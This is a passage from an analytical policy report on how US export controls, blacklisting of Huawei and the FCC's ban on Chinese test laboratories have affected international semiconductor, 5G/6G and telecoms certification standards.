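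All six associations attended the 2024 meeting in Miyazaki (World Semiconductor Council, 2024). They met the next year in Qingdao, China, with Nanxiang Chen of YMTC as chairman (World Semiconductor Council, 2025). YMTC had by then been on the Entity List for more than two years. The leader of the American delegation came from SanDisk, which competes with YMTC in flash memory. In June 2026 all six met again in Geneva, where AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, led the American delegation, and Shanghai was chosen for the 2027 meeting (World Semiconductor Council, 2026).

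The council agrees on methods of measurement, the least demanding of the four kinds of agreement, but does not write product standards. Its members have settled on a common formula for the share of water that factories reuse, and they plan common methods for estimating how much PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, escapes from factories.

The governments of the six also hold an annual Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors. China attended in 2014, according to the meeting's *Chairman's Summary* (2014), but the *Chairman's Summary* (2015) does not list it among the delegations. That omission came seven years before the chip controls, so China's absence in any one year would be weak evidence that the controls drove it away.

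In 2026 standards fared better than subsidies at these meetings. The governments planned a workshop for October, and the council asked them to devote it to standards and regulations. They had held workshops on subsidies in 2024 and 2025, after exchanging information on 42 support programmes, but did not indicate that they would hold another. The council attributes part of the difficulty with subsidies to disagreement over what counts as a support programme. A government that reveals or cuts its subsidies puts itself at a disadvantage if others don't do the same, but it loses very little by sharing its plans for standards.

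### RISC-V and chiplets

Cooperation has been more strained on two newer technologies. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic operations a processor can carry out. Companies pay to use rival instruction sets such as Arm's, but anyone can design a chip around RISC-V for free. Its governing body began in the United States and became a Swiss association in 2020. Calista Redmond, its chief executive at the time, said that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were not an American organisation, because they worried about US trade restrictions. No restriction had affected the body when it moved.

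Moving protects the association more than its American members, who must still obey US law. In October 2023 legislators from both parties urged the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working with Chinese organisations on it. The Commerce Department told Congress in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule deals with RISC-V. American and Chinese companies have kept working on it together, but the United States has lost some control over the organisation, much as it had to give up its role in ICANN.

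RISC-V could split into incompatible versions even if no one leaves the international standards effort. It has a small common core and many optional extensions, and companies may add their own. If Chinese designers settle on one set of extensions and Americans on another, software for one group's chips may not run on the other's. In 2025 China's national chip committee formed its own working group on RISC-V. The group might coordinate Chinese contributions to the international standard or define a Chinese version.

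Chiplets are small chips joined in one package to work like a single larger chip. They are particularly useful to China because combining several chips that its factories can make partly substitutes for an advanced chip that they can't. Intel, AMD, Arm, Samsung, TSMC and others launched Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), a common standard for connecting chiplets, in March 2022. The Chinese company Alibaba joined the UCIe board that August, two months before the American controls.

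China released its own standard for the same connection in 2025. SESEC's *SAC/TC 599 (Semi-conductor) 2025 Highlights* (2026) lists five parts, which cover general principles, the protocol, the data link and the physical connection for two kinds of packaging. UCIe's first version already covered both kinds. This is the closest thing to a rival standard in the chip record, but it may not be one. SESEC does not say whether a chiplet that follows the Chinese standard would connect to one that follows UCIe. The standard is also only a recommendation under Chinese law, so Chinese companies can still use UCIe.

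China has worked on international standards alongside its own. According to SESEC, the same national committee has led 12 published international standards and has six more in development. In 2025 it proposed three projects on AI chips to an IEC committee and put forward 15 Chinese experts. It also published 26 domestic standards that year.

### Agreement on the controls themselves

Governments have had more trouble agreeing on export controls than engineers have had agreeing on chip standards. The main forum for export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has kept common lists of weapons and civilian technologies with military uses since 1996. China is not a member, but Russia is, and all members must agree to any change to the lists. Members have agreed on few important additions since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which Western governments blame on Russian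 obstruction.

The United States and its allies have bypassed the forum. In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers and certain advanced chip technologies, and it waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. Britain, France, Japan and others had adopted similar lists. The December 2024 package also contained exemptions for allies, according to The Asia Group. This arrangement resembles mutual recognition of test results, but it applies to export licences and exists only among countries that broadly agree about China.

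Voting rules may help explain why cooperation has been harder on security subjects than on technical ones. One country can block a change in the Wassenaar Arrangement but not an IEC draft. Export controls also resemble a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that keeps selling while others stop gains their customers. Even Japan and the Netherlands, both American allies, took most of a year to follow the US controls of 2022.

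### Survival or a slow split

No study seems to have measured how the controls affected any of these standards bodies. A researcher could do this for SEMI by comparing attendance before and after October 2022, because its posted committee minutes name the companies present. For now, two explanations fit most of the record.

One explanation is that cooperation survived because these standards contain little secret knowledge. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, yet anyone can download the HBM standard. It specifies the connections, signals and timing between the memory and the processor, but not how to make memory chips thin enough to stack or how to bond a stack without ruining it, which is where Chinese manufacturers are behind. An American company therefore gives away almost nothing by drafting these standards with a Chinese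 company, and both need them to sell to the same phone and server makers.

Another explanation is that the split has only begun. Standards take years to write, and committees started some of those published since 2022 before the controls existed. China's institutions for setting its own chip standards are also new. Its national chip committee began its first term in November 2022, though the government had proposed it in early 2021, so the October 2022 controls can't have prompted it. In 2023 JEDEC contacted the committee "to help prevent fragmentation of standards". In 2025 the committee added four working groups and began preparing four more. Chinese companies are also buying more from one another, which shrinks the market that a common standard serves. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* reports the same theme at SEMI's main Chinese trade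 show.

The first explanation fits memory better, because Chinese and foreign companies sell chips for the same devices. The second is more plausible for chiplets and factory equipment, where Chinese companies that can't buy foreign tools need domestic tools that work together, whatever foreign factories use. A split could come sooner if Beijing made its chiplet standard mandatory or Washington required licences for work on RISC-V, but neither has done so.

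## What happened to mobile network standards after Huawei was blacklisted?

Networks around the world still use one 5G specification, and the committees that wrote it are now writing 6G. But the blacklisting made those committees harder for American companies to take part in. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei was already one of the largest participants, so American engineers could hardly avoid it without leaving the meetings. For several years American companies were unsure what they could legally say there, and the US government rewrote its export rules three times to keep them taking part.

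### How companies write a mobile standard

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. Seven standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and India run it, and a company takes part by joining one of them. The work starts with written proposals, called contributions. An engineer from Ericsson might propose a way for a phone to report its signal quality to a base station, and engineers from rival companies will propose others. A working group discusses the proposals over several meetings and often merges them. The chair decides when the group has reached consensus. If the group can't agree, the chair may call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

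3GPP collects the finished specifications into numbered releases, and the seven bodies publish the same text as their own standards. A phone bought in Shanghai therefore works in Chicago if it supports the local frequencies.

Companies care which proposals win because many of them hold patents on what they propose. In 2016 Huawei wanted 5G to correct transmission errors with a method called polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred a different one. The working group chose the other method for users' data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection, so each side got part of the standard and some of the royalties.

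Mobile networks began sharing one worldwide specification fairly recently. In the 3G era, they used several incompatible systems, including China's own TD-SCDMA. According to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a study of four standards bodies, China developed TD-SCDMA partly to depend less on foreign technology, but its policy now encourages companies to take part in international standards instead.

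### The summer of 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Under the export rules, describing technology aloud can count as transferring it, so some conversations with Huawei now needed a licence. A few days later the department issued a 90-day licence allowing dealings with Huawei that were necessary for developing 5G standards.

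Many companies were more cautious than the rules required. Dave and Prentice (2019), in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout*, reported that Intel, Qualcomm, the research firm InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had restricted their employees' informal conversations with Huawei. LG Uplus said it had no formal policy and was limiting contact voluntarily. Doug Jacobson, an export-control lawyer, called bans on contact excessive, because the rules restricted technology transfers but still allowed people to talk.

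Export law exempts published information, and 3GPP posts its contributions online, so formal sessions carried little legal risk. Informal conversations were the difficulty, because engineers often settle their disagreements in small side meetings, where they explain unpublished work to persuade each other. At a 3GPP meeting in California in early June, Balazs Bertenyi of Nokia, one of the organisation's chairmen, said it would document more of these conversations than usual and make the records public.

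In 2019, 3GPP chairs also briefly had to make a statement at meetings about complying with US export rules. On 3 June, 3GPP had published its own statement on dealing with listed companies, which it dropped after members objected. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Wi-Fi standards, restricted Huawei engineers from reviewing papers for its journals. Dave and Prentice reported that it reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department cleared it to do so. IEEE (2019) replaced its 22 May statement with a new one on 2 June.

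American standards bodies protested, but they disagreed about the law. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work, told the Commerce Department on 6 June that the export rules did not cover open standards meetings. According to Gesmer Updegrove's *26 Consortia Seek Clarity on Huawei Restrictions from Dept. of Commerce* (2019), 26 industry consortia asked on 14 June for an explicit exemption.

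In August, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, took a position close to ANSI's. It removed the 5G clause from the temporary licence, saying that existing rules already dealt with standards work. ANSI's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019) notes that an accompanying opinion confirmed that technology anyone could obtain and pass on was exempt, but that giving Huawei controlled technology without a licence was illegal. Engineers had lost their explicit permission to work with Huawei on 5G, and they still had to judge for themselves which remarks were exempt.

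### Three rewrites of the rules

BIS replaced the August opinion with a proper exemption ten months later and then widened it twice.

| Rule | Whom companies could share with | What they could share without a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology, for work in a standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Much of the Entity List | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption technology, if the standard was meant for publication |
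| July 2024 | The whole Entity List | The same items, including for work on standards already published, such as testing whether products meet them |

"Low-level" here means technology that is not on the department's list of controlled items, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. None of the rules let companies discuss their most sensitive technology.

The 2020 rule covered Huawei alone, and the department kept adding other Chinese organisations to the list. BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) reports that all 22 relevant comments on the rule were broadly supportive, but most warned that companies were still unsure how to behave when other listed organisations were present. The problem affected the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications that let mobile operators combine radio equipment from different makers. In August 2021 Nokia suspended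 its technical work there because the United States had listed some of the alliance's Chinese members. It resumed the next month, after the alliance changed its participation rules.

The 2022 rule was meant to settle the matter, but it applied only to organisations listed under one provision of the regulations. According to BIS (2024), the department had by then listed more than 400 organisations under other provisions since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. The 2024 rule removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the export regulations.

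BIS also reported that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. Much of this account comes from companies and associations that wanted a wider exemption, so it may overstate the damage. Still, BIS had little reason to exaggerate the side effects of its own controls.

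The government defended both the listing and the exemption on security grounds. By 2022 BIS was arguing that anything that limited American influence in standards bodies threatened national security, because other countries would fill the gap. Officials were using a security claim to protect the ordinary procedure of standards committees from an earlier security measure, whereas theorists of securitization expect such claims to override ordinary procedure.

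The exemption also applies outside telecoms, and in 2022 BIS asked for comments on whether it was adequate for AI. A method for testing AI models could probably qualify if its drafters meant to publish it, but test questions that evaluators keep secret to prevent developers from training their models on them would not.

### What the sanctions changed

The mobile network standard did not split, but two studies measure what happened within the standard-setting process. In *Who steps into the void?*, Qingqing Chen treated the sanctions as an outside shock to cooperation between Huawei and its American counterparts, and tracked the proposals of 67 companies on neither side of the dispute across 535 3GPP meetings.

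Chen found that a third party became more influential when it had the technical ability to replace either side, which Chen calls the substitution effect. For instance, if American engineers could no longer work closely with Huawei on antennas, a European company with similar expertise could take its place. This effect was stronger for companies that the other participants already knew well. A third party also became more influential when it connected the two sides and could carry ideas between them, which Chen calls the brokerage effect. This effect was weaker when the two sides' technologies were similar, perhaps because they then needed less help understanding each other.

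The sanctions therefore changed who shaped the standard, and some of the benefit went to companies Washington had not been trying to help. But Chen's study offers little evidence on whether they made the standard worse or delayed it. 3GPP finished Release 16, the second release of 5G, in mid-2020, a few months late, but by then the pandemic had forced its meetings online.

The other study examines an earlier stage, when engineers invent the technology that companies later propose. *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation* (Koski, 2026) uses 106,117 patent applications that 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8.5% listed inventors in both the United States and China. These mixed teams mostly worked within one company, for example in an American company's Chinese laboratory. Chinese and Western companies jointly filed fewer than 2% of the applications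 even in the peak year.

Koski measured how much each company relied on mixed teams in 2010 and 2011, long before the dispute. Koski's index of fragmentation was how quickly such teams were disappearing each year among companies outside the sample. If fragmentation reduces collaboration, companies that had relied heavily on mixed teams should lose more of them in years when such teams are becoming rarer elsewhere.

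An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation, weighted by a company's earlier reliance on mixed teams, cut the probability of US-Chinese collaboration on a patent by 2.1 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average. Fragmentation had no significant effect on collaboration between Europe and China. Chinese companies reduced collaboration most consistently, while American companies showed no significant change. Before 2018, companies with high and low reliance on mixed teams had followed similar paths, which supports the view that the dispute caused the later gap.

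The index reflects anything that made mixed teams rarer, though, including travel bans. The estimated effects on collaboration were largest from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic would have hurt the same companies most. Koski interprets the result as the combined effect of export controls, tighter regulation and companies' own decisions to separate, so the 2.1 points can't be attributed to Huawei's listing alone.

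Joint invention seems to have suffered more than joint standard-setting. Inventors have to share unfinished ideas, often for years, while members of a standards committee mostly have to defend proposals that anyone can download. This difference helps explain why memory-chip standards survived the export controls. It suggests that AI evaluators from rival countries would find it easier to agree on a published test than to develop one together.

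### Do Chinese companies steer the standard?

Some of the American pressure on Huawei came from a fear that China would shape 5G to serve its own interests. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warned that Chinese dominance of 5G would threaten the West's security and economic growth. Huawei holds more of the patents needed to build 5G equipment than any other company, and Chinese companies together hold a third of them, according to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*.

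The evidence on participation is less alarming. In the data behind *Global Rivalry*, Chinese engineers made up a growing share of attendees at 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the Internet Engineering Task Force, but Westerners were still a clear majority in all three. The Chinese share of working group chairs was well below their share of attendees. Huawei sent more people to each body than any other company. Like other large companies, it also held more chairs than its attendance alone would suggest. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many posts at 3GPP.

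3GPP's rules make it hard for any one company or region to take control. Members elect chairs every two years by secret ballot, and a candidate normally needs 71% of the votes to win in the first round. Successive chairs must come from different regions and companies unless nobody else is available. Doug Brake of the Washington think tank ITIF told Bloomberg that nobody could really sneak anything into a 3GPP standard because the process is open (ITIF, *Huawei's Clout So Strong It's Helping Shape Global 5G Rules*, 2019).

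Brake's point answers the worry about hidden weaknesses better than the worry about money. Hundreds of rival engineers can read a proposal and look for a trap in it. But they may adopt a good proposal from Huawei knowing that they will owe the company royalties, and Huawei can build a strong position by making many good proposals. *Global Rivalry* also warns against assuming that chairs are neutral. They are volunteers whose employers have a stake in the outcome, and they can delay a discussion or decide when it is over. Experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair, and Huawei has been hiring many experienced people, so its share of these posts may grow.

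The worry is more justified at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency whose members are governments. Chinese participants have won more leading posts there and made many proposals, while Western companies have preferred bodies run by industry. The ITU's standards also matter more in poorer countries, some of which adopt them as regulations. If Western companies had left 3GPP to avoid Huawei, they might have caused the Chinese dominance that their governments feared.

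### WAPI, the standard China tried to impose

China has tried before to replace part of a wireless standard on security grounds. In 2003 it issued its own Wi-Fi security standard, WAPI, and ordered manufacturers to use it in all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country, with a final deadline in June 2004. WAPI checked who was joining a network and encrypted the traffic. China's security concern was legitimate, because researchers had shown that ordinary Wi-Fi security was easy to break.

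But the encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with one of a small group of Chinese companies, some of them competitors. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect. In March 2004 the US Secretary of State, the Commerce Secretary and the Trade Representative wrote to Beijing in protest, and at trade talks in April China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. China then proposed WAPI as an international standard. In 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC voted it down and chose the IEEE's improved security instead.

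Chinese regulators later required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well, so manufacturers put both systems in the phones they sold in China. Few people used WAPI, but the requirement added to manufacturers' costs.

The 2003 rule threatened to split the technology, because a device without WAPI would have been illegal in China. The 2019 listing restricted a company but did not change the specification. Intel's threat was also strong in 2004 because China depended heavily on foreign chips. A similar threat would be weaker today, because Chinese companies make most of the parts for a 5G network.

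China later got much of what it had wanted from WAPI by a different route. Chinese cryptographers designed and published ZUC, an encryption method for mobile networks. Outside experts found a weakness, the designers fixed it, and in 2011 3GPP added ZUC to the 4G standard as an option alongside two existing methods. The 5G standard includes it too. Chinese networks can use a Chinese cipher, and a foreign phone maker that wants to sell in China needs only to support one more published option.

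### One specification for 6G

3GPP is now writing the 6G standard and still plans a single specification. In June 2026 it agreed the timetable for Release 21, the first to include 6G. According to *Will there be a 7G?* (Aijaz, 2026), 3GPP will set the requirements for 6G in 2027, complete the overall design during 2028 and finalize the detailed protocols in December 2028. Commercial networks are planned for around 2030.

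Chinese and Western companies also share a technical starting point for 6G. Montojo (2026) writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of 6G's air interface, the radio link between phone and base station. Montojo leads technical standards at Qualcomm, which earns large royalties from 5G and gains from continuity. But building on 5G also makes a split less likely, because companies on both sides already use it and own patents in it.

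Disputes over radio frequencies and network architecture could still fragment 6G standards, according to the analyst Stéphane Téral (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*). Frequencies have always varied by country. The United States is trying to clear a band just above 7 gigahertz for 6G, while China and many other countries have set aside a band just below it for mobile networks. Different bands make phones more expensive, but one specification can cover both, as 5G's already does for dozens of bands.

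Governments are more involved in 6G than they were at this stage of 5G. On 27 July 2026 the United States and 24 other countries launched the Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security. The Pioneer's *India joins US-led initiative to develop secure 6G networks* (2026) reported in September that India had joined. 第一财经's *美国宣布和24国组建6G研发联盟* (2026) says the US agency in charge wants cooperation on standards, research, market access, security and spectrum. Members include Finland, Sweden and South Korea, the home countries of Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, so the group could equip a complete network without China. Paul Dabbar, a senior Commerce Department official, has since urged allies to coordinate on 6G equipment (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*).

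So far the coalition looks like a group of buyers and sellers that will argue for its own preferences inside 3GPP. IANS's *India backs global call to action on 6G leadership, security* (2026) reports that its principles include openness and interoperability, which fit a common standard better than a separate one. *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes the aim as containing China but argues that no small coalition can dictate the standard. The magazine has an interest in that conclusion, but 3GPP's voting rule supports it. A proposal needs 71% of the votes, so any group with 30% can block it.

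The coalition could still do unintended harm. ITIF (2021) warned that governments risk splitting global standards when they set strategic priorities for them. If ministries start telling companies how to vote, engineers will find it harder to reach technical compromises like the one over polar codes.

The US government's timetable for 6G adds a smaller risk. According to 第一财经, a Qualcomm executive said that the government wants at least three 6G devices ready before the Los Angeles Olympics in the summer of 2028 and commercial service in 2029. 3GPP does not expect to finish the detailed protocols until December 2028, so the first devices would have to use unfinished specifications. The South Korean operator KT did much the same with 5G at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and South Korea then adopted the common standard.

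Countries differ much more over who may supply the equipment. In November 2022 the US telecoms regulator stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and another Chinese maker, ZTE. The United States has also restricted which foreign laboratories may test telecoms equipment. Britain has ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The European Union has a common framework for dealing with high-risk suppliers but leaves most decisions to its members. A British network and a Chinese one can therefore follow the same 3GPP standards while their governments disagree about whether Huawei's equipment is safe.

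Aijaz thinks the most likely outcome beyond 6G is a common technical baseline with regional differences in security, spectrum, AI rules and procurement. Mobile networks already work partly this way. 5G's encryption options let countries choose their own cipher, and supplier bans are separate from the specification.

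## Why did the United States stop accepting some foreign telecoms test laboratories?

The United States has stopped accepting test results from laboratories that the Chinese government controls, and from 1 December 2028 it will accept none from any laboratory in China. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and telecoms, gives three reasons: it regards the laboratories as a security risk, it has caught one falsifying results, and China has no agreement to accept American results in return. The limits on a device's radio signals have not changed, so telecoms has kept its common standards while one of its largest arrangements for accepting foreign tests is ending.

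### How a radio device gets approval

A company that wants to sell a new phone in the United States first sends it to a test laboratory. The laboratory measures whether the phone's signals stay within the permitted power and frequencies, and how much radio energy a user's body would absorb. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to approve the phone. The FCC sets the limits and accepts reports and approvals only from organisations it recognises. Makers of some equipment may instead declare that it complies, without using a recognised laboratory.

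The FCC relies on accreditation bodies, which assess each laboratory against the ISO/IEC 17025 standard at least every two years. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order of 30 April 2026, these bodies do not consider national security. At that time the FCC recognised about 600 test laboratories and 39 certification bodies, of which 23 were in the United States and 16 in Canada, Singapore, Britain and four EU countries.

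The United States has eight mutual recognition agreements that cover telecoms equipment, including one from 1998 with the European Union. In some, each side accepts only the other's test data, and in others it also accepts some of the other's certifications. Every agreement lets a government challenge a particular foreign certification body and stop recognising it.

### The change of 2015

By the FCC's account, until 2015 it recognised laboratories only in the United States and its agreement partners. A 2014 order opened the system to accredited laboratories in other countries. Three American accreditation bodies may assess laboratories in China, so Chinese laboratories could test devices for the American market once one of these bodies had accredited them, without China having to promise anything in return.

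After this change, foreign certification bodies still had to come from a country with an agreement, so an organisation in the United States or a partner country still made the final decision on each device. The FCC (2026) therefore overstated the change in a press release of 8 April, which described it as allowing both testing and certification anywhere in the world.

Most consumer electronics come from Chinese factories, and testing a device near the engineers who can fix it is convenient. Chinese laboratories tested more than 82% of the new devices approved for sale in the United States in 2025, while U.S. laboratories tested about 4%, according to agency data reported in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026).

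The FCC's April press release gave a lower figure, "more than 75%", for the share of devices tested in all countries without a reciprocal agreement. The FCC was probably being cautious. Elsewhere it cites 2024 figures from the testing company Sporton, which show that American laboratories tested 3.6% of devices and those of agreement partners tested 12.5%. That leaves about 84% for countries without an agreement. The FCC says it has recognised "hundreds" of laboratories in those countries.

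### From 23 laboratories to a whole country

| Date | What the FCC did | Laboratories affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2025 | Barred laboratories that foreign adversaries or other listed organisations control | Those it found to be controlled |
| September 2025 | Refused recognition or began to withdraw it | 15 |
| February 2026 | Withdrew recognition | 6 more |
| 30 April 2026 | Proposed to end recognition in every country without a reciprocal agreement | Hundreds |
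| 29 October 2026 | Adopted the proposal, with effect from 1 December 2028 | Hundreds |

The FCC (2025) began enforcing the May 2025 rule in September 2025. Under the rule, an organisation counts as controlling a laboratory if it holds at least 10% of the shares or votes, and laboratories must report any holding of 5% or more. The barred owners include everyone on the Entity List. The US government created that list to restrict what foreign organisations could buy, and the FCC now also uses it to decide whose test results to accept.

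By April 2026 the FCC counted 23 laboratories that it had refused or removed, including some whose recognition had expired without renewal. One name appears twice in the list, so the correct total may be 22. Several of the laboratories belonged to Chinese government institutes. Others were joint ventures between CCIC, a state-owned Chinese inspection group, and Western testing companies, including UL of the United States and TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

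The April proposal went much further because it was based on a laboratory's location rather than its ownership. The FCC (2026) planned to phase out the affected laboratories over two years. It also asked for views on milder measures, such as a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each device tested in a country without an agreement, or a longer wait for approval.

The FCC's commissioners adopted the ban unanimously on 29 October. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports that the ban covers certification and accreditation bodies as well as laboratories, and prohibits any testing for the FCC in the countries concerned. A laboratory in Shenzhen will therefore lose recognition even if its owner is American.

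### Security

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that Chinese laboratories get confidential information about devices, often months before they go on sale, and could steal intellectual property or let insecure equipment into the country (*FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026)). The Justice Department had advised the FCC that a foreign adversary could exploit the system on a broad scale to take American companies' trade secrets.

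The FCC also argues that Chinese law can force companies to help the intelligence services. It considers this power strongest over laboratories that the Chinese government owns, but thinks it extends to any employee working under Chinese jurisdiction. The FCC therefore shifted its focus from who owns a laboratory to where it operates. The April order also requires laboratories and certification bodies to disclose where their testing and certification staff work, although the FCC delayed the start of the requirements to provide new information.

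Laboratories in China became the hub of device testing for commercial reasons, and Washington now worries that Beijing will use the hub to gather information. Farrell and Newman call this use of a hub the panopticon effect. They expected governments that fear becoming targets to withdraw from the network, as the United States is now doing.

The FCC has published little evidence that such theft happened. Its main example is the iPhone X, whose face-unlocking feature Chinese phone makers copied surprisingly quickly, but the FCC does not show that a test laboratory leaked anything. By April 2018, when the copying alarmed Apple's executives, the phone had been on sale for about five months, so competitors could buy one and take it apart. Many people in Chinese factories had also handled it.

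The claim about insecure equipment is weaker. These laboratories measure radio signals and do not search a device's software for hidden access. The certification bodies, none of which is in China, are responsible for screening out equipment the FCC has banned as a security risk. A dishonest laboratory could help disguise a banned product, but a certification body would still have to miss it.

### Reliability

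The best evidence against a Chinese laboratory is of copied test data, not spying. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that 33 approved devices had relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. The reports came from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan. When the FCC confronted it, the laboratory admitted copying data between reports and blamed poor review by its staff. On 9 June 2026 the FCC opened proceedings to withdraw the laboratory's recognition.

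Accreditation had not prevented this. The FCC requires a laboratory in mainland China to be accredited by one of the three American bodies, so American assessors had presumably found SLG-CPC competent. Assessors check equipment, procedures and training on occasional visits, and a laboratory can pass those checks and still invent results afterwards. Another American regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, withdrew its acceptance of some Chinese laboratories in January 2026 and said it could not rely on paper compliance in countries without the rule of law.

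The FCC also finds it hard to punish foreign companies. It has complained that some avoid penalties because it can't serve legal documents on them in time. Its leading example is a Chinese doorbell-camera manufacturer that it accused in 2024 of making false declarations. The FCC would have the same difficulty with a foreign laboratory. Laboratories in the United States, it says, must answer its questions.

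None of this shows that Chinese laboratories are less reliable than others. One proven case among hundreds of laboratories is weak evidence about the rest, and the FCC did not compare error rates between countries in its April order. It could make that comparison, because certification bodies already retest a sample of the products they have approved. Sorting those results by the country of the original test would show whether Chinese laboratories wrongly pass devices more often. In terms of the model earlier in the report, the FCC ended recognition without estimating p, the chance of a wrong pass.

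The FCC also dealt with SLG-CPC under its existing rules. Concerns about reliability are therefore a good reason to check laboratories more closely and remove individual ones, but a poor reason to ban all of a country's laboratories.

### Reciprocity

The October rule depends on reciprocity. Carr argued in April that more than three quarters of testing took place in countries that "have refused to commit to reciprocal treatment" of American laboratories. Since 2015 Chinese laboratories had earned fees from testing for the American market, while American laboratories had no guarantee of similar business in China. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that this imbalance undermined testing capacity in the United States. RF Safety Laboratory, an American testing company that stands to gain from a ban, wanted the FCC to reject laboratories from any country that requires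 domestic testing.

A country can meet the condition with a mutual recognition agreement or with a trade agreement that promises equal treatment for each side's testing bodies. The United States has free-trade agreements of this kind with 17 countries, and by April 2026 the Trump administration had signed nine new trade deals with similar promises.

The resulting list does not match the countries the United States trusts. Nicaragua, Bangladesh and Cambodia have qualifying agreements. Switzerland, India, Thailand and Ukraine had no telecoms recognition agreement with the United States in April, and the FCC did not name them among its trade partners. If they sign no qualifying agreement by December 2028, their laboratories will be in the same position as China's. A laboratory in Zurich is unlikely to worry American intelligence officials more than one in Managua, so security alone can't explain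 the rule.

The American and Chinese governments disagree about which side refused a mutual recognition agreement. According to Xinhua, China's Commerce Ministry says it repeatedly proposed talks and the American side responded negatively. The FCC says the countries concerned refused. CKC Certification Services, an American certification company, had suggested that the United States seek an agreement with China first and impose restrictions only if China declined.

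Negotiators could remove only the objection about lack of reciprocity, since Beijing could agree to accept American test results. But the May 2025 rule would still exclude laboratories that the Chinese government controls, and in April the FCC left open the option of barring every laboratory in a foreign adversary country, regardless of any agreement with that country. An agreement might therefore restore recognition only to privately owned Chinese laboratories, or to none.

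### Capacity and cost

Moving the tests will be a large job. If Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025, all the others tested 18%. Even if those others all qualify, they will have to test between five and six times as many devices by December 2028, assuming the total stays the same. The shortage could be smaller than this calculation implies, because they may have spare capacity and testing companies with branches in several countries can move equipment and staff.

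China's Commerce Ministry predicts that the ban will raise testing costs and slow product launches, hurting American businesses and consumers among others. Chinese analysts interviewed in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, expect it to disrupt electronics supply chains, including American ones. The ministry and the analysts both have an interest in predicting harm, but the 82% figure makes some disruption likely.

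American industry mostly argued for better supervision. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the FCC to focus on the testing itself and on products already on sale, and to investigate any certification body that approved devices without proper tests. The testing company SGS suggested that the FCC choose which products to audit. A trade group for American laboratories asked the FCC to narrow the wording of a planned accreditation rule, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*.

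The FCC accepted much of the advice on supervision and also adopted the ban. It addressed the worry about capacity with the two-year delay and a faster review for products that use new technologies and are tested in American or partner-country laboratories. These products normally need an extra check by FCC staff, which takes two to six weeks, and the FCC estimates that skipping it would save about four weeks. It expects the faster review to encourage laboratories in those countries to expand.

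The FCC's replies on cost are less convincing. It estimated that the May 2025 rule would take each of 706 recognised organisations two hours of a lawyer's time and eight of an administrator's, as Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) reported. That comes to $1,056 each, or about $746,000 a year in all. In April 2026 it put the savings from faster reviews at $770,000 a year and the cost of reporting where employees work at $16,000. Both calculations leave out the cost of moving tests from one country to another. In April the FCC explained that companies would move tests only if doing so was profitable, but from December 2028 those using Chinese laboratories will have no choice.

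China's market regulator also argued that requiring laboratories to disclose where their employees work broke the non-discrimination rules in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The FCC replied that those rules do not apply to conditions for accrediting testing bodies, though the text it quoted comes from the agreement's 1979 predecessor. The current agreement only encourages members to admit foreign testing bodies on equal terms, so China would have a difficult case against the wider ban even if the WTO's appeals body were working.

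### Why recognition ended and the standards did not

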